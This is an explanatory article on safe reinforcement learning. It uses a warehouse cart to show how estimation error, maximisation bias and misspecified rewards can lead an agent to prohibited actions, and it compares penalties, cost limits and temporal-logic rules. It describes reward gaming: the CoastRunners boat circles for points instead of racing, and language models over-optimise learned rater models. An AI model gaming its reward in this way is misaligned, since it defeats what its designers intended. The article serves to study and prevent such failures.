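# Keeping reinforcement learning agents from prohibited actions when their estimates are wrong

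## Background: rewards, estimated values and prohibited actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise its total reward over time. The method produced AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and the survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists driving, manufacturing, finance and healthcare among its other uses.

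In most of these settings, the designers want the agent never to take certain actions. Safe reinforcement learning is the subfield that deals with this problem. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the subfield's goal as maximising cumulative reward while satisfying safety constraints, during both training and deployment. This is hard because an agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, and the estimate can be wrong. It may contain estimation error, a gap between the estimate and the true quantity that more relevant data can reduce. There may also be misspecification, which means that the designers wrote down a reward or rule that differs from what they meant, and more data cannot correct this. Either fault can give a prohibited action the highest estimated value.

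### The decision problem

A cart that carries goods through a warehouse, for example, might choose between two routes on every trip. The designers want to prohibit one route, a short crossing through a zone where people work. The other is a permitted detour where nobody works. A trip by the crossing is worth 9 to the warehouse and a trip by the detour is worth 6, because the detour takes longer. One crossing in ten ends in contact with a person, while the detour involves no contact. Each contact counts as a cost of 1, and the designers set a limit of 0.01 contacts per trip on average.

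The standard model for such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For the cart, "at the junction" is a state, "cross" and "detour" are the actions there, and the transition probabilities include a 0.1 chance that crossing leads to a contact. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything that affects them. For example, if the work zone fills up at shift changes, the state has to include the time of day.

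The agent's objective is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), the discount factor γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. This gives the agent a mild incentive to reach the reward sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Designers can set γ = 1 when a task has a fixed and known length. The cart makes one decision per trip, so its numbers here are undiscounted.

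A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It may be deterministic ("always take the detour") or assign each action a probability.

### Learning what actions are worth

To choose well, the agent needs to know what each action leads to in the long run. The action-value function, or Q-function, captures this. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, the Q-function satisfies a recursive condition, the Bellman equation:

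Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (expected value, over the next state s′, of the largest Q(s′, a′))

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action available in whatever state comes next. If the designers know the transition probabilities, they can solve this equation by computing the right-hand side over and over until the values settle. Usually they don't know them. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, gets around this with samples. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in s′, it nudges one estimate:

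Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is the difference between the value calculated from this experience and the agent's previous estimate, and the step size η sets the fraction of that difference added to the estimate. Suppose the cart starts with estimates of zero and η = 0.5. Its first crossing raises the estimate for crossing to 4.5, the second to 6.75 and the third to about 7.9, and further crossings bring it closer to 9. The estimate for the detour rises towards 6 in the same way.

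When a task takes several steps, value estimates spread backwards from the reward. Murphy gives the example of a corridor of three squares with a reward of 1 for stepping off the far end, γ = 0.9 and η = 1. After the first episode, the agent values stepping off the end at 1. After the second, it values moving from the middle square to the last at 0.9, because the last square is now worth 1. The value for the first square doesn't reach 0.81 until the third episode. The estimate for an action thus depends on the estimates for later actions, and an error in a later estimate spreads back to the earlier ones.

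The greedy choice is the action with the highest estimated value. An agent that always chose greedily could get stuck, since it would never find out whether a neglected action is better than its estimate. A common remedy is to pick an action at random with a small probability ε and act greedily otherwise. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the greedy action 95% of the time and the other 5%. This kind of exploration conflicts with a prohibition, because a cart that had already learned to prefer the detour would still enter the work zone on one trip in twenty. The convergence guarantee for Q-learning has the same problem. The estimates approach the true values if the step sizes shrink properly and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, including the prohibited ones.

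If the cart learns from reward alone, its estimates settle at 9 for crossing and 6 for the detour. Crossing is then the greedy choice, so the cart crosses on every trip once exploration stops. Over a thousand trips it earns 9,000, where the detour would have earned 6,000, but it touches someone about 100 times, where the limit allows 10. Both estimates are correct, so the problem is misspecification rather than estimation error. The reward leaves out the people in the zone, and more trips would not change the cart's behaviour.

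### Tables and neural networks

The cart at its junction needs a table with two entries. A table is convenient because updating one entry leaves the others unchanged. But a cart that steers by camera has more possible states than any table could hold, and it will encounter most of them at most once. Designers then replace the table with a neural network, which takes the state as input and computes the estimates using adjustable weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the network's estimate and the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The deep Q-network of 2015, which outperformed people at various Atari games using screen images as input, made this approach famous.

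A network gives an estimate for every state, including states the agent has never visited. This is useful, but it is also a risk when some actions are prohibited, because all the states share the same weights and training on some can distort the estimates for others. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) describes one such effect in methods that train the policy directly instead of through a Q-function. When an action is invalid in the states the agent visits, training lowers its probability there, and shared features also lower it in unvisited states where the action is valid. Presumably, sharing can also make a dangerous action look safe, as when a hundred uneventful crossings of an empty zone could make crossing a crowded one look harmless.

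A network's estimates can also fail to settle, because the target in each update depends on the same weights that the update is changing. Training can become unstable when it combines three things: an approximate function in place of a table, targets built from the agent's own estimates, and data from a policy other than the one being evaluated. The classic example, Baird's counterexample, has seven states and no rewards, so the true value of every state is zero. A linear formula could represent those values exactly, yet the standard update makes its parameters grow without limit, and more data of the same sort would not help.

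### Cost as a second signal

Reward alone sends the cart through the work zone, so the usual next step is to record harm separately. At each step, the agent also receives a cost c(s, a), which for the cart is 1 when it touches someone and 0 otherwise. What was said about reward also applies to cost. The cost Q-function gives the expected total cost that follows an action. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) obtains it by replacing reward with cost in the definition of the Q-function, and *SGPC* (2026) writes the two functions side by side. A learned estimate of the cost Q-function is called a cost critic. Like any other estimate, it can be wrong, and an estimate that is too low makes a dangerous action look safe.

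For the cart, the true figures are these:

| Route | Expected reward per trip | Expected cost (contacts) per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 9 | 0.1 |
| Detour | 6 | 0 |

The framework that puts the two signals together is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Kushwaha and colleagues credit to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. Write J(π) for the expected total reward under policy π and Jc(π) for the expected total cost. The problem is then:

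maximise J(π) over all policies π, subject to Jc(π) ≤ d

where d is the cost limit. A CMDP can have several kinds of cost, each with its own limit. The cart has one, with d = 0.01. Always crossing gives Jc = 0.1, ten times the limit. Always taking the detour gives 0. Policies that mix the routes can qualify as well: the exploring cart that crosses on one trip in twenty averages 0.005 contacts per trip, within the limit. Altman showed that the best policy in a CMDP may indeed have to choose at random.

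A cost limit has to be on the same scale as the total it bounds. The general definition discounts costs as it does rewards, but *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) points out that many tasks set the limit as an undiscounted total per episode. "Contacts per trip" is a limit of this kind. If costs were discounted with γ = 0.99 on a longer route, a contact at the hundredth step would count as only 0.37 of a contact, and a policy could meet the limit while touching more people than the designers meant to allow.

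The limit also applies to an average, so a single trip can end in a contact without breaching it. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) calls this kind of limit weaker than a rule that must hold at every time step. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines both expected reward and expected cost under the true dynamics of the environment, which the agent doesn't know. The agent therefore has to rely on its estimates to judge whether a policy respects the limit in the actual warehouse, and those estimates may be wrong.

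Researchers have tried several ways to prevent prohibited actions. Constrained optimisation trains the policy to earn reward while keeping expected cost under d, often by subtracting a weighted cost from the reward and increasing the weight whenever the policy exceeds the limit. Shielding adds a component that blocks or replaces the agent's unsafe actions before they reach the environment. In verification, researchers take a trained policy and try to prove that it follows the rule within a model of the environment.

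### Prohibited actions and prohibited outcomes

The designers need more or less of this machinery depending on whether they are prohibiting an action, such as crossing the work zone, or an outcome, such as touching someone.

The first is easy to enforce if the agent's list of actions contains the prohibited one. Designers can use an action mask, which *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) defines as a function that assigns 1 or 0 to every pair of state and action. The agent chooses only among the actions marked 1. Game-playing programs have long used masks to rule out illegal moves, and *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives a theoretical justification for the practice. If the designers mark "cross" with 0 at the junction, the cart takes the detour, whether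 its estimate for crossing is 9 or 9,000. A penalty is less decisive. In a study of chess, *VAM* (2026) notes that a finite penalty discourages a masked action, and that the best policy gives the action zero probability only as the penalty grows without bound.

With the mask, the cart gives up 3 units of reward on every trip, even at night when the zone is empty. A mask also requires the prohibited behavior to be on the list of actions. If the cart's actions are wheel speeds and steering angles, there is no "cross" action to mask. The cart crosses through many small movements, each of which would be acceptable in some other position, so the designers are back to prohibiting an outcome.

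Many real prohibitions combine the two. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) represents a prohibition as the actions it might apply to, paired with the effect that makes them wrong. In its example, an agent may not move to a cell if the cell holds apples and lies in foreign territory. The agent can easily check for that effect by looking at the cell before moving. A contact in the work zone is harder to check for, because crossing only sometimes leads to one, and it hasn't happened yet when the cart has to choose.

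Enforcing a prohibition on an outcome requires predicting more than one step ahead. Under the strictest standard in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an action is safe only if the agent can still avoid every unsafe state afterwards, whatever the environment does. The article's example is a drone flying between buildings in a gusty wind. In one cell beside a building, both of the drone's available moves can end in a collision if the wind is unfavorable. Entering that cell is therefore unsafe, even though the drone hasn't hit anything yet.

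Most of the difficulty in keeping agents from prohibited behaviour comes from this second kind of rule, because the prediction can be wrong. If the prediction comes from a model that wrongly marks a state as harmless, a shield built on that model offers no protection there. If it comes from experience, the harm may be too rare to show up in time. The chance that the cart's first ten crossings all pass without a contact is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An agent that averaged what it had seen would then estimate the harm from crossing at zero, the same as for the detour, and its reward estimates would favour crossing. More crossings would correct the estimate, but about one in ten would cause a contact.

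## Why the action with the highest estimate can be a prohibited one

A cart that makes its first ten crossings without a contact has one bad estimate. Most agents compare many estimates, and a greedy agent chooses the action with the highest one, which tends to be an action it has overestimated. A prohibited action can therefore have the highest estimate even when its true value is low.

### The highest of several noisy estimates

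Suppose that each estimate equals the true value plus an error, Q̂(a) = Q(a) + e(a), and that every error averages zero. No single estimate is then biased. But the highest estimate is always at least as large as the estimate for any particular action, so its average is at least as large as any action's true value:

E[max Q̂(a)] ≥ max E[Q̂(a)] = max Q(a)

The two sides are equal only if the truly best action always has the highest estimate. If errors sometimes give another action a higher estimate, the left side is larger.

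*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in business decisions. In one example, three alternatives are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a manager who always picks it expects 0.85 and on average gets nothing. The gap between the estimate and the result shrinks as the true values move further apart. A correction to the paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some of the numbers behind this last finding but did not change the finding.

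Reinforcement learning researchers use the term maximisation bias for the tendency of the highest of several uncertain estimates to be too high. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified it as a main cause of the failures people had when they combined Q-learning with neural networks. If m actions are equally good and their errors are spread evenly between −b and b, the highest estimate is too high by b(m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. That is a third of b for two actions and 0.82b for ten. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that if the errors for equally good actions average to zero but aren't all zero, the highest estimate must be too high, whether the errors come from random noise or something else.

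For a prohibition, the size of the overestimate matters less than whether it changes the choice. Take one permitted action that the agent knows to be worth 1, and m prohibited actions that are truly worth 0. The agent's estimates for the prohibited actions carry independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each of these estimates stays below 1 with probability 0.841, so all of them do with probability 0.841 to the power m. The chance that some prohibited action looks best is therefore

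1 − 0.841ᵐ

Four times as much data would halve the standard deviation, which gives the last column here:

| Prohibited actions (m) | Chance that one looks best, error 1 | Chance that one looks best, error 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 90% |

More data makes a prohibited action much less likely to have the highest estimate, but a longer list of prohibited actions can cancel that improvement. The list grows quickly when several agents act together, because every combination of their moves counts as an action. For that setting, *QSIM* (2026) derives an upper bound on the overestimation that grows with the square root of the number of agents.

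The cart can go wrong even when only one of its actions is prohibited. Suppose the designers correct its reward by subtracting 40 for each contact. Crossing is then worth 9 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, less than the detour's 6, so the reward now favours the right route. But there is still a 35% chance, as before, that the first ten crossings cause no contact, and a cart that averages its rewards would then still estimate crossing at 9. Even after 100 crossings, which cause about ten contacts on average, there is a 21% chance that its estimate for crossing is above 6.

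A cart that keeps learning eventually corrects the mistake, because it continues crossing until the estimate falls. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) found in *Maxmin Q-learning* that some overestimation speeds up learning when the uncertain part of the environment turns out to be valuable, because it draws the agent there. When the uncertain part is a work zone, each crossing that corrects the estimate is also a violation.

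### How the error reaches earlier decisions

Q-learning's target for an action includes the highest estimated value in the next state, so errors in later estimates spread back to earlier ones, especially errors that are too high. If the agent overestimates an action in the next state, that estimate is likely to be the highest, and the error then raises the estimated value of the action that led there.

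Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning has a small example of this. The agent starts in a state where it can go right, which ends the episode with a reward of 0, or left. Going left also gives a reward of 0, but leads to a second state with several actions (eight in the versions described here). Each of these ends the episode with a random reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and variance 1. The expected reward for going left is therefore −0.1, so the agent should go right.

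If the agent has tried each of the eight actions once, the highest of its estimates averages about 1.3. If it has tried each action 25 times and averaged the rewards, the highest estimate still averages about 0.18. Both are above 0, so "left" looks better than "right", even though every action that follows "left" has a negative average reward.

Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing*, ran this example 100,000 times. Their agent explored at random on a tenth of its moves, so even a perfect learner would have gone left 5% of the time. After 500 episodes, Q-learning went left nearly twice as often as that. Zhu and Rigotti (2021), in *Self-correcting Q-Learning*, got a similar result over 10,000 runs. Early in training, their agent went left much more often than right.

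The excess can persist because overestimates and underestimates behave differently. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derives separate upper bounds on how long each lasts, and the bound for overestimates can shrink more slowly. Because these are only bounds, the difference need not appear in every run, but it did appear in the average of ten runs of Sutton and Barto's example.

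Overestimation would not affect behaviour if every value were too high by the same amount, because the ranking of the actions would stay the same. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that in practice the errors differ between states and actions, so the updates spread wrong rankings. They tested the deep Q-network on Atari games, which suited it well because the games are deterministic and add no noise. In the six games they show, the network's value estimates were still well above the rewards it went on to collect by the end of training. In the two most extreme cases, its scores dropped when the overestimation began.

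### Corrections for the average error

Ordinary Q-learning uses the same estimates to choose the best next action and to value it, so an error that gets an action chosen also inflates its value. Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, introduced in 2010, separates the two jobs. The agent keeps two tables, A and B, and updates one of them at random after each experience. To update A, it finds the action a* with the highest value in A, but takes that action's value from B:

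target = r + γ Q_B(s′, a*)

Because B learned from different experiences, its errors don't depend on why A picked the action. A sometimes picks an action that isn't the best, and B values that action correctly on average, so the average result is at or below the true maximum. Despite this downward bias, the method helps in Sutton and Barto's example, where Waltz and Okhrin's double Q-learning agent went left about 6% of the time. With neural networks, van Hasselt and colleagues used the existing network to choose the action and an older copy of it to value that action. The two networks are related, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the resulting correction as partial.

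Another approach is to train two critics and use the lower of their estimates, as the algorithm TD3 does. Lan and colleagues generalised this to any number of critics. Their formula assumes that all actions are equally good and that errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1. With ten actions and no discounting, one critic gives a target that is 0.82 too high on average. Two critics reduce this to 0.46, and four reduce it to almost zero. With more than four, the target is too low. The right number of critics depends on the number of actions and on the errors, which designers don't usually know.

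*Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method that allows finer adjustment. It shortlists the K actions with the highest estimates in one table, then picks the shortlisted action with the highest estimate in the other table and uses that estimate as its value. With K = 1 this is double Q-learning, which estimates too low, and with every action on the shortlist it is ordinary Q-learning with two alternating tables, which estimates too high. At some K in between, the two biases should roughly cancel. Li, Tan and colleagues designed the method for large sets of actions, where they found that both biases grow.

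These methods aim to reduce the average error, but an agent whose errors average zero can still rank its actions wrongly. In the example with ten prohibited actions, Double Q-learning would split the data between two tables, so each table's errors would have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The agent usually acts on the average of the two tables, which brings the standard deviation back to 1, so a prohibited action still has the highest estimate 82% of the time. Double Q-learning does better in Sutton and Barto's example because the error there comes from taking the maximum over later actions, which is the step it corrects. It does little to reduce noise in the estimates the agent compares when it chooses an action.

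Taking the lower of two estimates does affect the ranking if the agent also uses it to choose actions, because it penalises actions on which the critics disagree. For a prohibited action to look best, both critics' estimates of it must now be above 1. With the same data split between two independent critics, this happens for at least one of the ten actions about 45% of the time, down from 82%, so the agent would still often choose a prohibited action. The improvement also depends on the agent knowing the permitted action's value. If the permitted action had little data instead, taking the minimum would penalise it. Two critics that learn from the same experiences will also tend to make similar errors, and if their errors were identical, taking the minimum would change nothing.

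Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy, according to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). The agent starts from a prior belief about the values and moves each estimate towards it, moving noisier estimates further. If the designers' prior is that prohibited actions are worth about 0, give or take 1, the agent halves each of the ten noisy estimates, and the chance that one beats the permitted action falls to 21%. The correction is only as good as the prior. The same selection problem affects a cost critic in reverse, since the actions that look safest tend to be those whose cost the agent has underestimated.

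### Actions missing from the data

An agent often has no experience of some actions. Designers may train it on a fixed log of past behaviour because letting it experiment would be dangerous, and the log covers only what people or earlier systems did. A neural network still estimates values for the missing actions, and researchers call the errors in these estimates extrapolation error.

Van Hasselt and colleagues demonstrated the basic problem without a neural network. They took ten actions with identical true values and fitted a polynomial to each action's exact values at a set of sampled states, leaving out two neighbouring states for each action. The highest of the ten estimates was above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial matched all its samples perfectly but made larger errors in the gaps between them. A learner can therefore fit its data exactly and still be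 badly wrong about an action in a state where it has no example.

Prohibited actions are especially likely to be missing from a log, since people who obey the rule leave no examples of breaking it. If the warehouse trains its cart on a year of trips by drivers who always took the detour, nothing in the log shows that crossing has a true value of 5. The network might estimate 3, in which case the cart behaves well by luck, or 12, in which case it crosses on its first day. A second year of detours would not correct the estimate, and a cart that learns only from the log cannot discover its mistake by trying. The updates can also spread the error, because the maximum in the target is taken over all available actions, including those missing from the log.

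### When the reward itself is wrong

A misspecified reward can produce the same behaviour even when the agent's estimates are correct. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The aim of the game is to finish the course quickly, but the agent's reward was the score, which came from hitting targets along the way. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way round the course and never finished, yet it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

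Circling the lagoon earned more reward than racing, and nothing in this account suggests that the agent had misjudged it. More accurate estimates would have given the agent even less reason to leave. Methods such as double Q-learning can't help here, because they bring the estimates closer to the true expected reward, which favours the wrong behaviour.

The cart's original reward, under which crossing is worth 9 and the detour 6, has the same fault. Suppose the cart's estimate for the detour is exact, but its estimate for crossing has a normal error with a standard deviation of 3. The cart then prefers to cross 84% of the time. This rises to 98% with four times as much data and 100% with perfect estimates. More data therefore makes the prohibited choice more common, whereas it made that choice rarer in the earlier calculation. The cart with noisy estimates is slightly safer only because its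 errors sometimes make the detour look better.

The designer has to change the reward or the rule. Subtracting a penalty for each contact works if the penalty exceeds 30, because one crossing in ten ends in a contact and crossing earns 3 more than the detour. With a penalty of 20, the cart would still cross, even though the reward takes the people into account. Similar gaps between the reward and what the designer wants appear in language models when training optimises too hard for a learned model of what human raters like. If nobody knows exactly where the reward is wrong, one option is to optimise it less, as a quantilizer does by choosing at random among highly rated actions.

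### Telling the two faults apart

A practitioner who sees the agent take a prohibited action needs to know whether the cause is an estimation error or a misspecified reward, since more training can fix the first but make the second harder to correct. The most direct check is to add up the actual rewards, rather than the agent's estimates, for runs that break the rule and runs that keep it, using a simulator if necessary. If the runs that break the rule earn more, the reward is misspecified. The cart's original reward fails this check. With a penalty of 40 per contact, a thousand crossings earn about 5,000 and a thousand detours earn 6,000, so a cart that still prefers to cross must have an estimation error. The comparison needs enough runs for the harm to occur at its usual rate, or it will repeat the agent's mistake.

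A second check compares the agent's estimates with the rewards it then receives. Waltz and Okhrin do this during training: they start episodes from random states, let the agent act greedily, and subtract the reward it collects from the value it had estimated for each action. A large positive average is a sign of overestimation. In a case like the boat race, the estimates could closely match the rewards, and if they match while the agent behaves in prohibited ways, that suggests the reward is at fault. The check covers only the states and actions that the greedy policy reaches, and an average near zero can hide large errors that cancel. It also relies on the agent's own reward, so it can't detect anything the reward leaves out. To detect that, the practitioner needs a separate record, such as a count of contacts or of completed races. If the reward rises while the count worsens, that suggests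 the reward is misspecified.

Retraining gives further evidence of whether estimation error or a misspecified reward is causing the violation. With ten equally bad actions and independent errors, each new training run is likely to favour a different action, and the problem becomes rarer as data accumulates. A misspecified reward tends to produce the same violation in every run, and more reliably with more data. But adding data helps distinguish the two causes only if the data includes the prohibited action. An agent trained on longer logs of detours might still prefer to cross because of extrapolation error, which the practitioner could mistake for a fault in the reward. Runs that use the same network design may also make the same errors, and so repeat a violation even when the reward is correct.

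The two faults can also hide each other. With a penalty of 20 per contact, crossing is worth 7, still more than the detour. But the cart's first ten crossings have a 26% chance of including two or more contacts, which would bring its average for crossing down to 5 or less. The cart would then take the detour and appear to have learned the rule. If it kept exploring, its estimate for crossing would rise towards 7, and it would start crossing again.

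## Writing the prohibition in a form the agent can be held to

A driver can follow the instruction "keep out of the work zone", but a learning algorithm needs a formula. Designers have several to choose from, and the choice determines what counts as a violation and how many violations the agent may commit. These are the main forms, roughly from loosest to strictest, with c = 1 for each contact as before:

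| Form | Formula | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | maximise J(π) − k·Jc(π) | Any violation that earns more than it costs |
| Expected-cost limit | Jc(π) ≤ d | Violations, if their average stays within d |
| Limit on the probability of violation | Pr(any violation) ≤ δ | Violations on a share δ of runs |
| Limit at every step | c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d for every t, on every run | No step above d |
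| Temporal-logic rule | for example, G(person → (¬enter W clear)) | Any sequence of events that fits the formula |

The order is only rough, because the numbers matter as much as the form. A large enough penalty can stop the cart from ever crossing, and designers can attach a permitted failure rate to a temporal-logic rule.

### How large a penalty has to be

As the previous section showed, the detour is better only if the penalty per contact is more than 30. With a penalty of 50, crossing is worth 4 and the cart should take the detour. But suppose the cart learned mostly from night trips, when few people are about, and so estimates the contact rate at 0.02 instead of 0.1. Crossing then looks worth 9 − 0.02 × 50 = 8, and the cart crosses. With that estimate, the penalty would have to be more than 150 to make the cart take the detour. In general, the penalty has to exceed the extra reward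 from breaking the rule divided by the estimated chance of harm, so no penalty is large enough if the agent estimates that chance at zero.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, tried to calculate the smallest penalty that makes the best policy safe. They consider tasks that end either at a goal or in an unsafe state, and they call a policy safe if it minimizes the chance of ending in an unsafe state. In their example, each ordinary step carries a penalty of 1, the goal is two steps away and the unsafe state is one step away. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is no larger than for an ordinary step, the best policy is to go straight there, because that ends the task sooner. Going to the goal is better only when the penalty for entering the unsafe state is more than 2.

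Their general rule is that the reward for entering an unsafe state should be below

min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D / C }

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. D is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish from any state. C measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. To find it, take each pair of policies, find the state where their chances of finishing safely differ most, and take the smallest of these differences. The less the agent's choices affect safety, the larger the penalty has to be.

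For the cart, R_min = 6, R_max = 9, D = 1 and C = 0.1, so the formula gives −30, which replaces the reward of 9 on trips that end in a contact. The two routes break even at −21, which is the same as subtracting 30 from 9, so the formula's penalty works but is larger than necessary. *ROSARL* also claims that any reward above the bound makes the best policy unsafe. That isn't true of the cart, because at −25 crossing is worth 5.6, still less than the detour's 6.

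Designers rarely know D and C, so the practical version of the method sets C to 1 and estimates the penalty as the agent's lowest value so far minus its highest. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that this version beat existing methods in simulated robot tasks. They expect the penalty to keep growing in random environments, because accidents lower the value estimates. For the cart, however, the penalty could stop growing too soon. If the cart uses Q-learning and starts from estimates of zero, the detour keeps the value of the junction from falling below zero, so the penalty settles at 0 − 9 = −9. Crossing is then worth 7.2, and the cart keeps crossing.

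Discounting makes the required penalty larger when harm comes late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers an agent that receives −C at every step once it has entered an unsafe state. Suppose an unsafe action leads to such a state within H steps. For the action to rank below a safe one, even if the agent earns the highest reward until then and the safe action earns only the lowest, C has to satisfy

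C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must be above 1.7 if the harm comes within 100 steps, but above 151 if the harm can take up to 500 steps.

Both formulas assume that the reward has an upper limit. Without one, no fixed penalty is enough. If urgent orders sometimes make crossing more valuable, a cart facing a penalty of 50 crosses whenever an order makes crossing worth more than 11 before the penalty. A larger penalty raises that threshold but doesn't remove it. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, objects more broadly that penalising prohibited actions gives no guarantee about what the agent learns, including whether it will break a rule deliberately.

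Setting a very large penalty coefficient to be safe can make training noisier and the resulting policy too cautious, as *CSPO* (2026) notes. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, acknowledges that penalties work with standard training methods and often give acceptable results after moderate tuning. It objects to using them for convenience when a requirement is not negotiable.

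Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, give another reason to avoid penalties. In a chemical plant, the reward might be the yield, and they find it inappropriate to use the same number to account for an explosion that could kill people. A large negative reward for explosions will generally lead the agent to avoid them, but the operators can't tell from it how likely an explosion still is.

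### Limits on averages, probabilities and single steps

With an expected-cost limit, designers state how much harm they will accept and leave the reward unchanged. Let p be the share of trips on which the cart crosses. On average, the cart earns 9p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 3p and causes 0.1p contacts per trip. A limit of 0.01 contacts per trip means p can be at most 0.1, so the best policy crosses on one trip in ten, chosen at random, and earns an average of 6.3 per trip.

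Over a thousand trips, this cart crosses about 100 times and touches someone about 10 times. It meets the limit exactly, but if the designers meant "never cross", it breaks their rule about 100 times. In that case, they should have assigned a cost of 1 to the crossing itself and set the limit to 0. Costs can't be negative, so their average can be zero only if the cart never crosses. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, describes a similar way to rule out forbidden states.

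The random choice can also be a problem because, as Szepesvári points out, it is hard to justify a system that decides at random how to treat someone. If the warehouse requires a deterministic policy, the cart has to take the detour every time and loses 0.3 per trip. Checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is easy for the cart, but the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

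Geibel and Wysotzki limit the probability of a violation instead. They define risk as the probability that a run ends in an error state, and they prove that this equals the expected undiscounted total cost if the agent incurs a cost of 1 only once, on reaching an error state. If a trip can involve at most one contact, limiting the chance of a contact to 1% is the same as limiting expected contacts to 0.01. The two limits differ if the cart can continue after a contact. A policy that causes ten contacts on one trip in 500 averages 0.02 contacts per trip, which exceeds the limit on expected contacts, but only 0.2% of its trips involve any contact, which is within the 1% limit.

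A probability limit also needs a stated period. The cart that crosses on one trip in ten has a 1% chance of a contact per trip, but it is almost certain to touch someone within a thousand trips. To keep the chance of any contact in a thousand trips below 1%, it could cross only about once in 10,000 trips.

If designers care most about the worst runs, they can limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. For the cart that crosses on one trip in ten, the worst 5% of trips include the 1% of all trips that have a contact, so they average 0.2 contacts per trip. A limit of 0.01 on this average would allow the cart to cross on only one trip in 200.

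A limit at every step is stricter than any of these. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque in a robot arm, where exceeding the limit even once can permanently damage the hardware. If the warehouse requires zero contacts at every step, the cart can't cross while crossing carries any chance of contact. In theory, designers can encode this limit by sending every violation to a failure state with a heavy penalty, but they must again work out how large the penalty must be. In practice, many systems use a shield or similar component instead.

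### Rules about the order of events

Some rules depend on what has already happened. Suppose the warehouse allows the cart to cross the zone, but once the sensors detect a person there, the cart must not enter until they report the zone clear. A cost that depends only on the cart's position and action can't express this rule, because the same move from the same position may be allowed on one trip and prohibited on another.

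Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to ordinary logic. "G A" means that A holds at every step from now on, and "F A" means that A holds at some step. "A W B", or weak until, means that A holds at every step until B becomes true, or forever if B never does. With → for "if … then" and ¬ for "not", the warehouse's rule becomes:

G(person → (¬enter W clear))

If the sensors detect a person at any step, the cart does not enter the zone from that step until the sensors report it clear.

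A program can check this rule with a finite automaton, which is always in one of a few states and changes state as events occur. This one needs three states and starts in "open". It is designed for sensors that never report "person" and "clear" at the same step.

| Present state | Event at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Open | No person detected | Open |
| Open | Person detected, cart does not enter | Blocked |
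| Open | Person detected, cart enters | Violated |
| Blocked | Zone reported clear | Open |
| Blocked | No clear report, cart does not enter | Blocked |
| Blocked | No clear report, cart enters | Violated |
| Violated | Anything | Violated |

The designers then add the automaton's state to the agent's state. The state "at the junction" becomes two states, "at the junction, open" and "at the junction, blocked", and the cart learns a separate value for crossing in each. If the designers assign a cost of 1 to moving to "violated", the rule becomes an ordinary constraint on cost.

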